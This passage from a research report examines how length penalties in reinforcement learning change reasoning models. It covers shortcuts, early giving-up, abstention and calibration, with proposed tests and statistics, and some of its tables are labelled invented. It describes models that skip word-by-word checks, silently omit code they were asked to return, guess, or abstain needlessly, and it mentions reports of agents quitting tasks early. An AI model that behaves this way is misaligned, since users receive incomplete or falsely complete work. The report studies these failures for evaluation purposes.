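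## Testing whether the model gives up sooner or takes shortcuts

Accuracy and token counts show how many tokens a length reward saved and how much accuracy the model lost, but not how the model now fails. To find out, a developer has to look at how each failed attempt ended, then check whether the model would have failed the same way without the length term.

### Three models, tested alike

The tests for giving up, like the later ones for abstention, calibration and doubt, compare the starting model, a control arm and the length-trained model. The control is necessary because reinforcement learning changes a model even when the reward ignores length:

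$$\text{length-trained} - \text{start} = (\text{control} - \text{start}) + (\text{length-trained} - \text{control})$$

The first bracket is the effect of reinforcement learning itself, and only the second is the effect of the length term. Without a control, a developer may miss real harm or blame the length term for harm it didn't do, as in these invented results:

| | Starting model | Control | Length-trained | Change from start | Effect of length term |
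|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems solved | 40% | 55% | 42% | +2 | −13 |
| Long texts proofread correctly | 94% | 85% | 84% | −10 | −1 |

In the first row, the length-trained model seems slightly better than it was before training, but the length term has cancelled most of the improvement that training would have produced without it. In the second row, nearly all of the drop comes from training on something other than proofreading.

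The control needs the same questions, group size, number of updates and method of computing advantages as the length-trained model. It also needs a generous token limit during training, because a limit acts as a length-shaped reward if responses often hit it. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary GRPO and an 8,000-token limit. Its average response on AIME problems fell from 27,300 tokens to 6,200, even when 64,000 were available. A control trained under such a limit would already have learned to be brief, so comparing against it would understate the harm from a length penalty. Developers should therefore report how often each model's responses hit the limit during training.

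All three models need the same prompts, sampling settings and token limit at test time. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports tests of models trained with different token limits, both at their own limits and at a shared limit of 4,096. Raising the training limit above 256 tokens brought no clear gain on problems like those in the training set, but accuracy on other kinds of problem kept rising. The pattern was the same in both tests, so it came from training, not the test limit. A test set that resembles the training data could therefore miss the harm from limiting length in training.

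The developer should also test several checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training). In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), Qwen3-4B received a higher reward for short outputs whether they were right or wrong. Its reasoning at first became shorter without losing correct answers, but unexpected effects followed. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes a similar pattern. Continued pressure to shorten the reasoning eventually removed it altogether, faster than the model could learn to keep its suggestions tied to the input. A good result at one penalty strength also does not carry over to a stronger one, since *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that stronger penalties reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

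### Hard problems the model can solve

The basic persistence test uses problems that are hard for the starting model but within its reach. A reasonable choice is 100 problems that it solves in 10% to 60% of 16 attempts, with a length limit high enough for nearly all attempts to finish. The test leaves out problems the starting model never solves, because failing them is not evidence of giving up.

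As with the accuracy curves, the developer should then discard those attempts and sample new ones, this time from all three models.

Each failure then goes into one of four classes:

| Class | Rule | Example from the polygon problem |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | Reaches the token limit without an answer | Stops halfway through sorting the crossings |
| Guessed | Gives an answer that its working doesn't support | "550", without looking for triple crossings |
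| Abandoned | Stops by choice with steps left undone and no answer | "I don't know", after 700 tokens |
| Wrong after full work | Carries a method through to the end but makes a mistake | "443", after sorting every crossing and miscounting one |

A program can find the truncated responses, but a person or another model has to read the rest. The reader shouldn't know which model wrote a response, although its length may reveal this. It helps to have two readers label the same hundred or so responses, to see how often they disagree. Readers should label some correct responses too, because a model that guesses correctly has still taken a shortcut.

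Truncated responses need their own class because a length term often makes them rarer. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), on models that can reason before deciding, reports that about a third of reasoning traces failed to finish within 4,096 tokens after training without a length penalty, compared with about a tenth after training with a penalty that started at 3,072 tokens. The penalty would look helpful to an evaluator who counted every unfinished trace as a lack of persistence, but harmful to one who counted only wrong answers.

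Suppose the control and the length-trained model each make 100 attempts, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Control | Length-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 55 |
| Truncated | 25 | 5 |
| Guessed | 5 | 23 |
| Abandoned | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong after full work | 12 | 9 |

The two models are equally accurate, but guessed and abandoned attempts rose from 8 in the control to 31 in the length-trained model. To interpret that rise, the developer can run both models again with twice the limit and see how the control's 25 truncated attempts end. If most of them reach right answers, the length-trained model is giving up on work that would have succeeded. If they repeat the same reasoning until they hit the new limit, the length term has mostly replaced endless reasoning with quick guesses. That saves money, but users now get wrong answers where they used to get no answer.

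### Asking the model to be thorough

A model that skips work may have lost the ability to do it, or may only have stopped doing it by default. To investigate, the developer can rerun the problems and ask the model to work through every step and check the result before answering.

All three models should get this request on every problem, including the ones they solved the first time. If the developer retries only failures, some will succeed by chance. On a problem with a 40% pass rate, 40% of the retries would succeed even if the request did nothing. The request may also help the control.

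So the useful measure is the gap between the control and the length-trained model. Suppose the control scores 55% and the length-trained model scores 42% without the request. If they score 57% and 55% with it, the gap has shrunk from 13 points to 2, and the length-trained model can evidently still do most of what the control can. If they score 68% and 55%, the gap is still 13 points, and the request hasn't undone any of the length term's effect.

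A gap that remains is harder to interpret. The model may have lost the ability, or it may not be following the request to write more. Counting tokens helps, because if the model writes no more than before, the result doesn't show whether it has lost the ability.

### Long mechanical tasks

Shortcuts are easiest to see on tasks made of many simple steps. A model that can check the spelling of one word can check 2,000, so if it skips some, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

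The small LessWrong experiment from the start of the report used two such tasks. It trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalizes length only in correct answers. It sampled eight responses per problem and subtracted the mean reward of the other seven from each response's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Most of the tests used a copy trained for 100 updates at $\alpha$ = 0.4.

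#### The spelling check

In the first task, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens. There was one, "independant". The starting model recited and checked each word, and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. The length-trained model was right in 84%. In half of its wrong attempts, it went through the text a paragraph at a time and reported no mistakes.

That is about eight attempts. The remaining eight errors compare with six for the starting model, so the paragraph shortcut accounts for most of the drop. The model took this shortcut at the beginning of the trace, before it had spent many tokens. The authors infer that the penalty had affected how the model plans its work, as well as when it stops. When they asked it to think step by step, it went back to checking word by word, so it could still use the careful method but no longer always did.

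The weakness of this result is that the 94% and 84% compare the length-trained model only with the starting model, not with the copy trained without the penalty. A hundred updates on mathematics problems might have made the model give up sooner on proofreading even without the penalty.

#### The refactoring task

The second task came from a benchmark for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The model received a class (a group of related functions called methods) and had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that called it, and return the complete program. This time the comparison included all three models, with 50 attempts per task. The length-trained copy had 100 updates at $\alpha$ = 0.4 and another 60 at 0.6, while the control had 100 in total, so the two differed in the number of updates as well as the length term.

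Accuracy fell sharply on two of the tasks. The length-trained model wrote the new function correctly and then copied out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out every method after it. None of those methods needed changes, so the researchers reordered the code to put one that did need an edit near the end, and performance recovered completely.

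The model was therefore skipping text it only had to copy, while still making the edits that mattered. The paper calls this a nuanced form of laziness, in which the model completes the task in essence. That seems generous, because the user asked for the whole program, and a coding agent that saved this output over the original file would delete working methods. A reader could paste the missing code back in, but only after noticing it was gone.

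Another model read the reasoning traces for signs that methods would be left out, but it couldn't detect the omissions. A developer therefore has to check the output itself, for example by comparing the list of methods before and after.

Overall, the authors found no critically bad side effects. They also examined hints, backtracking, refusals and ordinary chat, which are more relevant to expressed doubt than to persistence. They warn that all their models were small, and that stronger compression might have different effects, since they couldn't reduce output below about 15% of its original length. They describe the two shortcut studies as qualitative. I would add that they looked closely at the refactoring tasks where accuracy had fallen most, which makes failures easier to find but is a poor basis for estimating how common they are.

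A fuller version of these tests would use many texts, each with zero to five mistakes in random places, so that "no mistakes" is sometimes the right answer. The code tasks would require edits at the beginning, middle and end of the file.

### How many trials are enough

With 100 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference between 94% and 84% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06 + 0.84 \times 0.16}{100}} \approx 0.044$$

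The ten-point drop is therefore about 2.3 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 19 points. If the two models were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But if the true drop is ten points, an experiment of this size has only about a 63% chance of finding a significant difference.

For the usual target of 80% (the test's power), with a 5% significance threshold, the number of attempts per model is about

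$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates.

| Drop to detect | Attempts per model |
|---|---|
| 94% to 84% | 150 |
| 94% to 89% | 480 |
| 50% to 40% | 390 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,560 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes three to four times as many attempts. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it is better to use 150 different texts than to run the same text 150 times. Repeating one text would measure performance on that text very well but wouldn't show whether the model skips words in others.

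For the hard problems, with 16 attempts each, the developer should calculate the difference between the two models on each problem and then average these differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 problems give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is enough to detect a drop of about 7 points with 80% power. Treating the 1,600 attempts per model as independent would give a misleading standard error.

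None of this accounts for chance differences between training runs with the same settings. These can arise because each run sees different random samples, and more test questions won't reveal them. Zavidnyi and colleagues ran their main experiment three times for each setting, which is a sensible minimum before attributing a small change to a length term.

Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. If a developer runs 20 independent tests and the length term has no effect on any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and the spelling result would no longer be significant with more than two tests. With ten tests, detecting the same ten-point drop would take about 250 attempts per model instead of 150. It takes fewer attempts to name one or two main tests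 in advance, treat surprising results on the others as leads, and repeat those tests on new questions.

### Budgets larger than those used in training

A model can do well at the token limit used in training and still be unable to use a larger one. Zavidnyi and colleagues looked for this in three small models (Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B). Their reward had no separate length term, only a cutoff at the token limit.

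After training with a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B beat its starting model by 34.8 points on AIME when both had 4,000 tokens, but scored 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. The same reversal, which the researchers call budget internalization, appeared in all 18 runs, covering three models with two training limits each.

Part of the gain at low limits came from the model learning to finish its reasoning in time. The starting model hit the 4,000-token limit on every AIME problem. When the researchers closed its unfinished reasoning and asked for an answer, its accuracy at that limit rose by 8.9 points on AIME and 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. On GPQA Diamond, it had often reasoned enough to answer but hadn't stopped.

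The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time, keeping the limit at 8,000 tokens for the reinforcement learning runs. They also fine-tuned the model on its own correct responses. The table shows accuracy on the AIME problems at four test limits.

| Training | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Standard, on contest problems | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
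| Standard, on grade-school problems | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Extra penalty near the limit | 44.2% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Answer requested at the limit | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Strong pull towards the starting model | 32.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short responses | 7.8% | 30.3% | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on responses cut at 4,096 tokens | 18.5% | 26.1% | 37.7% | 40.4% |

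No run here is a true control, which would have used the same contest problems with a limit too high to matter. The closest is the run on grade-school problems, which rarely need 8,000 tokens. It lost only 6.8 points at the largest test limit, compared with 22.3 for the standard run. This suggests that the cutoff caused much of the standard run's loss, though the two runs also used different problems. Training with a request for an answer at the limit nearly eliminated the loss, but it also eliminated the gain, so it may have changed the model very little.

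The two fine-tuned copies show that the effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. Both were trained on examples of about the same maximum length, but only the copy trained on artificially cut reasoning lost much accuracy. However, reasoning that runs past 4,096 tokens probably comes from harder problems than reasoning that ends naturally before then, so the two sets of examples may differ in more than how they end.

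The extra penalty is a length term that falls from 0 to −1 over the last 512 tokens before the limit. The model trained with it scored 6.5 points below the standard model at 64,000 tokens. Each model was trained only once and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap is too small to count as evidence against the penalty.

The researchers tested whether the model trained at 4,000 tokens was merely stopping early by removing its final answer, adding the word "Wait", and having it continue, up to four times. Accuracy on AIME at the 64,000-token limit didn't change. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself.

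I don't think this test is conclusive. The forced continuations added only about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens, which would bring the average AIME response to roughly 7,600. The starting model used 27,300, and it also did badly when limited to 8,000. The trained model may have lost the ability to reason for longer, or "Wait" may not be enough to make it do so. Extra tokens can also add nothing useful. In *To Think or Not to Think*, later increases in reasoning length under a reward for long responses tended to come with more repetition.

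The losses were smaller on other tasks. At the largest limit, the copy of Qwen trained with 8,000 tokens was only 2.2 points below its starting model on GPQA Diamond and 1.0 point below on the programming test LiveCodeBench. It used 8,300 tokens per programming response, compared with 38,300 for the starting model. That may be an excellent trade for someone who mostly wants code.

A developer can repeat the test with all three models at the training limit and at two, four and eight times that limit, recording accuracy and tokens used. If the control uses more tokens and improves while the length-trained model's length and accuracy stay the same, the length term has probably made the length-trained model stop too soon. If the length-trained model writes more but doesn't improve, encouraging it to persist won't be enough.

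### Released models and agents

The three small models have at most about five billion active parameters, but Moonshot's account of length-overfitting in the *Kimi K2.5* report suggests that larger models can behave the same way. The alternating scheme that Moonshot adopted as a remedy enforces its token budget only on problems where the model's average accuracy is already above a threshold. Moonshot reports that repeated checks and mechanical calculations, which it considers redundant, became much rarer in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from a family with about a trillion parameters. These steps may be redundant on contest problems, but reciting every word would have looked redundant in the spelling task too, so it would be worth testing this model on long mechanical tasks.

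Length penalties don't always prevent a model from using more tokens, as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash shows. Its penalty is tied to the effort setting, and its accuracy kept rising with effort on both software and hard reasoning tasks, though *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports smaller gains at the higher settings. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest this might work because, when the prompt states how much effort to use, the model can learn brevity as a response to that instruction instead of a fixed habit. DeepSeek's results don't include a control, so the penalty may still have lowered accuracy at maximum effort.

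A flat curve doesn't prove that a model is giving up, either. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on systems that run AI models, tested five models at five effort settings each. Moving Claude Opus 5 from high to maximum effort raised its success rate from 74% to 75% and its average cost per task from $9.89 to $17.40. The remaining quarter of the tasks may need something other than more reasoning.

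#### When quality drops after a release

Users often notice apparent laziness before developers do, but it may have nothing to do with training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in the spring of 2026 to three product changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Its tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence on most tasks, but users complained, and it reversed the change on April 7. A bug then made the agent discard its earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive.

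The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final responses. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. One test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after release. If the drop was three percentage points from a score of 70%, an unpaired comparison would need about 3,800 attempts per version to detect it reliably, so ordinary testing could easily miss it.

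Anthropic also writes that it used model training, among other methods, to make Opus 4.7 less verbose, but it doesn't describe a length penalty, and it attributes the drop to the instruction. The API didn't have these product changes and was unaffected, so a tester who wants to study training should use the API with a fixed prompt and effort setting.

The cause is much less clear for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers saw the models give up on assignments too early, but also get stuck in unproductive loops, which is nearly the opposite failure. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had probably missed them.

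The models do seem to use fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. In *OpenAI may be in cost control mode*, micjm (2026) compared models working on the same tasks in a public contest between coding agents. Both new models reasoned much less relative to their opponents than their predecessors had (p = 0.0064 for Astra and p = 0.00013 for Sol). micjm concludes that OpenAI tuned the models for cost and that they now think too little.

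Token counts alone can't support that conclusion, since a model may also use fewer tokens because it finds the answer sooner. Benchmark results are some evidence against a general habit of giving up. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several records for Astra, including 41% on a robotics test where the previous best was 20%. It also reports mostly negative feedback from users, but the main complaint is that Astra misjudges what they want.

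An outside tester can't build a control arm for GPT-6.2, but could still find out whether it gives up. The tester would collect unfinished assignments, rerun them several times at the same effort level and at a higher one, and use hidden tests to check whether the work is complete. The tester would need to count loops, early stops and false reports of completion separately. If higher effort or a plain request to finish the job usually led to complete work, the early stops would fit the definition of giving up. The tester still wouldn't know why the model stopped early unless OpenAI described the training.

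## Testing whether the model still says when it cannot answer

"I don't know" after 700 tokens can be the best possible response or a way of giving up, depending on the question. Without the word "regular", the polygon problem has no single answer, because the number of regions that the diagonals of a convex 12-sided polygon make depends on its shape. The number is 444 if the polygon is regular and 550 if no three diagonals meet at a point inside it. A model that notices this after 300 tokens and says so has no reason to continue. If it stops equally early on the original problem, it gives up a fair chance of reaching 444.

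A length reward may encourage the model to stop early on both answerable and unanswerable questions. A test with only unanswerable questions can't show whether the model recognizes them, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly. The test therefore needs matched pairs of questions, one answerable and the other missing a fact needed to answer it. It should report separately how often the model abstains when the question has no answer and how often it abstains when it could have answered.

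Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates questions that have an answer the model can't find from questions that nobody could answer with the information given. A test writer can label the unanswerable questions once for all models. Which answerable questions are too hard depends on the model, so the best available label is that model's pass rate under a generous token limit.

### Where reasoning models start

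Reasoning models had trouble abstaining even before anyone added a length term to their reward. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) collects over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg, without the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from, even on mathematics and science questions. That average covers only two pairs of models, both now old, but abstention also fell after the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3, a model family with public checkpoints from each stage of training.

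The benchmark counts an answer with a clear caveat as an abstention, so the drop may include lost hedging as well as lost refusals.

Kirichenko and colleagues also cut off one model's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning traces often included doubts, but the model still gave a definite answer. Shorter reasoning could therefore improve abstention by giving the model less room to invent the missing fact.

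Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied what models had noticed before they went wrong. They gave five models 1,000 flawed mathematics problems and an explicit option to say "I don't know". Some failed responses made up the missing details, while others kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. When the researchers interrupted the unfinished traces and asked for an answer, the models could correctly abstain on more than half of these problems. They could often explain the flaw too, but the researchers had asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was flawed.

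A second test avoids that problem. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and by the end of the trace most of the classifiers could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with over 80% accuracy. The models often didn't act on this information.

Liu and colleagues also tried Dynasor-CoT, which stops a reasoning trace once the model's trial answers agree. Averaged over the five models, it raised abstention on the flawed problems by about 20 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the answerable ones by about 4. The method involves no training, so stopping earlier can by itself increase abstention, at least when the prompt offers the option to abstain. The drop in accuracy shows why a test should measure both rates.

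### A reward for stopping when information is missing

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of how a length penalty affects abstention. The researchers first ran a study with people, recruiting 126 and keeping the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw six mathematics and common-sense questions and pressed a button to say whether each had a definite answer. They then typed the answer or explained what was missing.

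People took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, with an estimated difference of about 3% (95% interval roughly −13% to +21%). They recognized answerable questions more reliably than unanswerable ones, though they probably did better than chance on both. When a question was worth more points, they took about 13% longer than under the default instructions.

All seven reasoning models in the comparison abstained less reliably than people did, and their traces were probably longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The comparison slightly favours the people, because they saw worked examples and a reminder of the two options on every screen. The models were told in their prompt that information might be missing.

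In the models' traces on unanswerable questions, the first remark about missing information came within roughly the first quarter. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward, called SURE, that penalizes what follows this remark:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here acc is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions something missing. Another language model finds that sentence. If the first 1,000 tokens contain no such sentence, the last term is zero.

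Suppose a model's reasoning trace first mentions missing information at sentence 10, but the model doesn't abstain until sentence 40. Its reward is 0.625. If it had abstained at sentence 12, the reward would have been 0.92. A long search is not penalized if the trace never mentions missing information.

The formula also lowers the reward when the model mentions a possible gap in the question and then answers anyway, a side effect the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the model writes at sentence 5 of 50 that a price seems to be missing, then finds the price and solves the problem. It earns 0.55, but the same solution without the remark earns 1. On an unanswerable question, the reward favours abstaining over guessing, but a guess earns 0.5 if the trace never mentions the gap and less if it does.

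Some of the early remarks may also be false positives. The judging model had a balanced accuracy of 87% on single sentences. If it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary sentences, a 20-sentence trace with no such remark would have a 94% chance of getting at least one false flag.

#### Three rewards compared

The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using each of three rewards. The first rewarded only accuracy and served as the control. The second added the length penalty from the earlier payoff examples to every response, subtracting 0.0001 for each token above 200 (512 for the largest model). The third was SURE. All three counted a proper abstention as a correct response, and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable.

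All three rewards improved abstention on unanswerable questions, by 0.175 on average. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.02 with the accuracy-only reward (the control), 0.03 with SURE and 0.09 with the length penalty. The drop was therefore about seven percentage points larger with the length penalty than with the control, and about one point larger with SURE.

The length penalty shortened the traces by about 78%, compared with 45% for SURE, so this doesn't show that SURE is the better design at a given length. A weaker length penalty might have done as little damage as SURE. The training also divided by the standard deviation, which amplifies small penalties.

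The paper also reports each model's results on grade-school problems, some of which had a necessary number removed. The table shows the effect of adding the length penalty to the accuracy-only reward.

| Model | Right answers, complete problems | Abstentions, incomplete problems |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 75.2% → 72.5% | 69.1% → 71.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 73.8% → 73.0% | 71.8% → 66.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.8% → 62.8% | 72.8% → 87.2% |
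| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.6% → 68.2% | 69.8% → 69.2% |

With about 500 questions, changes of five points or less could easily be chance. Qwen gained 14 points on the incomplete problems and lost 14 on the complete ones, as we would expect if it had simply become more likely to decline. The Llama model lost 10 points on the complete problems and gained nothing on the incomplete ones. On the incomplete problems, SURE did worse than the length penalty with three of the four models and worse than the control with three. Its advantage is mostly in preserving answers to the complete problems, not in recognizing the incomplete ones.

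We would need every model's needless-abstention rate to tell whether the lost answers became wrong answers or needless abstentions, but the paper gives it for only one trained model. That model, Qwen trained with SURE, abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions in a separate test. The paper lists its accuracy on complete grade-school problems as 95.4% after 20 training steps and 76.2% after 200. If the abstention rate and the accuracy figures come from the same questions, needless abstention could explain nearly all of that drop.

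The mix of training questions makes this plausible. If the chance that a question is unanswerable is $u$, and the model would solve an answerable version with probability $p$, then abstaining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$. Abstaining pays when

$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

If a model can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones and would solve the answerable ones half the time, it would do best to decline everything once more than a third of the questions are unanswerable. The training set is above that threshold, with 60% of its questions unanswerable, but few users ask questions in those proportions.

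#### Telling the model that the task matters

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the models reasoned longer when the prompt said the task was very important. The length-penalized models added fewer tokens than the others, which the researchers interpret as a loss of flexibility. I calculated the percentages below from the paper's figures.

| Training | Unanswerable: usual tokens | Added | Answerable: usual tokens | Added |
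|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 1,261 | 293 (23%) | 1,055 | 160 (15%) |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 341 (29%) | 1,068 | 158 (15%) |
| SURE | 591 | 354 (60%) | 689 | 134 (19%) |
| Length penalty | 243 | 103 (42%) | 275 | 91 (33%) |

The length-penalized models lengthened their reasoning by a larger percentage than the starting models did, on both kinds of question. The percentages are approximate because the usual lengths are averages over all four models, while the added tokens are averages over only the three smaller ones. Part of the increase may also come from removing the usual prompt's instruction to stop as soon as possible.

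The penalized models still used more tokens when told that the task was important, but only about 350 in total, roughly a third of what the starting models used by default. For someone who needs a careful check, that total matters more than the percentage increase, because the problem still requires the same amount of work. The paper doesn't report whether the extra tokens improved the answers.

### When training never rewards abstention

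Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested models already trained to reason briefly. Several were trained with L1, the method that states a target length in the prompt. L1 rewards correct answers to mathematics problems and never rewards abstaining. The test used questions that a supplied passage doesn't answer, and the table shows how often each model acknowledged this. The last column shows results for the starting model with "Be concise." added to its instructions.

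| Starting model | Before | L1, exact target | L1, maximum | "Be concise." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.0% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.2% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 79.0% | 76.2% | 73.4% |

The smallest model's rate fell by 16.4 points, but the largest model's rise, from 75.8% to 79.0%, may be noise. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 questions. With that many, the rise would be only 1.2 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, while the fall would be more than five. It is safer to conclude that L1 training harmed the smallest model and had no clear effect on the largest.

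Asking for brevity changed the rates by less than three points, so the small model's loss probably comes from the training and not from short reasoning. But there is no control arm trained without L1's length term, and the rest of the training might have caused the same loss. Bottman and Oblomkov cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on answerable problems made models less willing to decline unanswerable ones. In that work, adding unanswerable problems to the training, with a reward for declining them, reversed the effect.

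The conflict with Tsvilodub and colleagues may arise because a length reward strengthens whichever short response the training rewards. A model can save tokens by saying "I don't know" if that can earn full marks, but a quick answer is always at least as good if abstaining earns nothing. The results fit this account, but the control in that study, which had no length term, also learned to abstain, so the reward for abstaining was enough by itself.

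The other possible explanation is model size. Zeng and colleagues found a similar drop, from 53.2% to 36.4%, in another 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a different method for shortening its reasoning. But the small and large models also differ in family and earlier training. The 4-billion-parameter models that improved in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study were rewarded for abstaining, so they don't show what happens to a model of that size without that reward.

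Reward and model size are therefore still confounded, and the prompts differed too. To separate the effects of reward and size, a researcher could train a small and a large model from the same family, each with and without a length penalty and with and without rewarded abstention, then test all eight resulting models with the same prompts. The researcher would also need to measure how often each model abstains needlessly, because Zeng and colleagues' test contains only unanswerable questions.

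### Paying for "I don't know" on questions that have answers

The choice of reward matters just as much when every question has an answer and the model only has to judge whether it can find it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. They tried penalties above and below the break-even value given earlier, about 2.3, and tested the model on 500 new problems.

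| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the problems. After training with the highest penalty, it abstained on almost all of them, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

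More surprisingly, the model trained with a penalty of 2.9 still answered 94% of the problems at the end, although answering initially earned less reward than abstaining. Within 40 updates, its accuracy on the problems it answered had risen above the required 75%, so answering became the better choice before the model had stopped doing it. Accuracy rose in much the same way in the runs with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained, so the improvement didn't come just from dropping hard problems. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached 77% to 80%, well short of the required 90%.

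The few abstentions in the 2.9 run were also reasonably well placed. The model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others.

None of these runs had a length term, but adding a length penalty that looks harmless on its own might turn a model that answers into one that declines. If an attempt loses 0.2 for its tokens and abstaining loses nothing, the accuracy needed for answering to score better than abstaining, with a penalty of 2.9 for wrong answers, rises from about 75% to 80%. That is roughly the highest accuracy the paper reports for this model.

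On a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov found that a model could be trained with a harsher reward if it had first become good at the task under a more generous one. For abstention, this suggests starting with a small penalty for wrong answers and raising it once the model's accuracy is high enough.

#### Adjusting the payment to the question

Pan and colleagues vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. They add $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts in the group that are right. With one right answer and three wrong ones, $\hat{p}$ is 0.25 and each abstention gains 0.5. If every attempt is right, each abstention loses 1.

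This leaves the threshold at 50%, although the paper presents it as an improvement on a fixed 50% threshold. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, an attempt earns $2\hat{p} - 1$ on average, so abstaining is already better by $1 - 2\hat{p}$. Adding the same amount again doubles this difference, but its sign still changes at 50%. On the polygon problem, a model with a 40% chance of success would be rewarded for saying "I don't know", which counts as giving up under the definition used here.

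The evidence for the method is also weak. It beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 parts of AbstentionBench, but a result at least that favourable would occur about 36% of the time if the two were equally good. At 0.3 times its full strength, the adjustment did much worse than at full strength or with no adjustment at all. Each setting was run only once, so this may reflect variation between runs.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) takes the opposite approach and penalizes needless abstention. On an answerable question, a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and "I don't know" gets −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" gets 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model also identifies what is missing. About 30% of the training questions are unanswerable.

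Under this reward, a model with a 50% chance of solving the answerable version of a question should abstain only if it is at least 60% sure that the question has no answer, or 83% sure if it can't say what is missing. The corresponding threshold for Tsvilodub and colleagues' accuracy-only reward was 33%. The stricter rule discourages the model from abstaining on answerable questions, but it also teaches the model to guess when it can't find an answer that exists, because admitting ignorance on such a question loses a full point and a wrong answer loses nothing.

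### Quitting partway through

A model can also start on a problem and quit once success looks unlikely. Davidov and colleagues tested their simpler stopping rule, described earlier, on mathematics problems that all have answers. A small neural network estimated the chance of success from the activations of two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the smaller model normally gets 16% right. When the method made it abstain on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. The larger model's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

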